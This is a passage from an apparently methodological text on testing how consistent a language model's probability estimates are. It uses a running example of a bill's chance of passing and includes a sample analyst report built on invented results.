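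Ranges also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives the same range to a bill passing by June, passing later and never passing. If the range is 55–80%, the lower ends alone total 165%, so no set of probabilities fits. A range of 10–35% allows each outcome a probability of one third, but it is too wide, because if two of the outcomes can't exceed 35%, the third can't be below 30%. A range of 20–45% for each is consistent.

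The lowest and highest answers across wordings aren't necessarily the ends of a model's range. Twenty wordings will usually produce a wider spread than five, even if the model hasn't changed. A better test for a range is to ask directly for the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, in several wordings, and check whether the limits stay about the same. Betting choices are also evidence. If a ticket pays 100 dollars when the event happens, a model with a range from 0.5 to 0.7 should readily buy it for 45 dollars and sell it for 75, but should be reluctant to do either at 60.

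### A sample report for the bill

Suppose an analyst asks a model about the bill in twelve wordings, six about passing and six about failing, and repeats each wording five times in fresh sessions. With invented results that match the running example, the report might read:

> The combined estimate, based on 60 answers from one model, is a 60% chance that the legislature will pass the bill by 30 June. The six wordings about passing had averages from 66% to 74%, with an overall average of 70%. The six about failing had averages from 46% to 54%, with an overall average of 50%. Answers to the same wording usually differed by two or three points. Before seeing the answers, the analyst decided to average each group, subtract the chance of failing from 100%, and give the two resulting chances of passing equal weight. Averaging the log-odds also gives 60%. The model's answers contradict one another,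 since its average probabilities for passing and failing total 120%, and rewording didn't remove the conflict. With both questions in one prompt, it gave passing a 70% chance when that question came first and a 50% chance when the question about failing came first. The model never answered 60%, and these results don't show whether it has a settled estimate.

The spread and the contradiction need separate lines because they mean different things. Variation of a few points within each group looks like noise. The 20-point gap between the groups is too large and steady to be noise, and the effect of question order suggests the model may be building its estimate around whichever question comes first.

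Further tests could change the first line of the report. If the model consistently gave 50% and 70% as its limits, and its choices fit them, the estimate should be "50% to 70%". If its answers kept changing with each new context, the analyst should state first that the model has no settled estimate, and present the 60% as their own figure.

The person who asked may not need to know which account is right. If they will act on any chance above 40%, both groups of answers support acting. If their threshold is 65%, only one group does, and they need better evidence than another average to decide.
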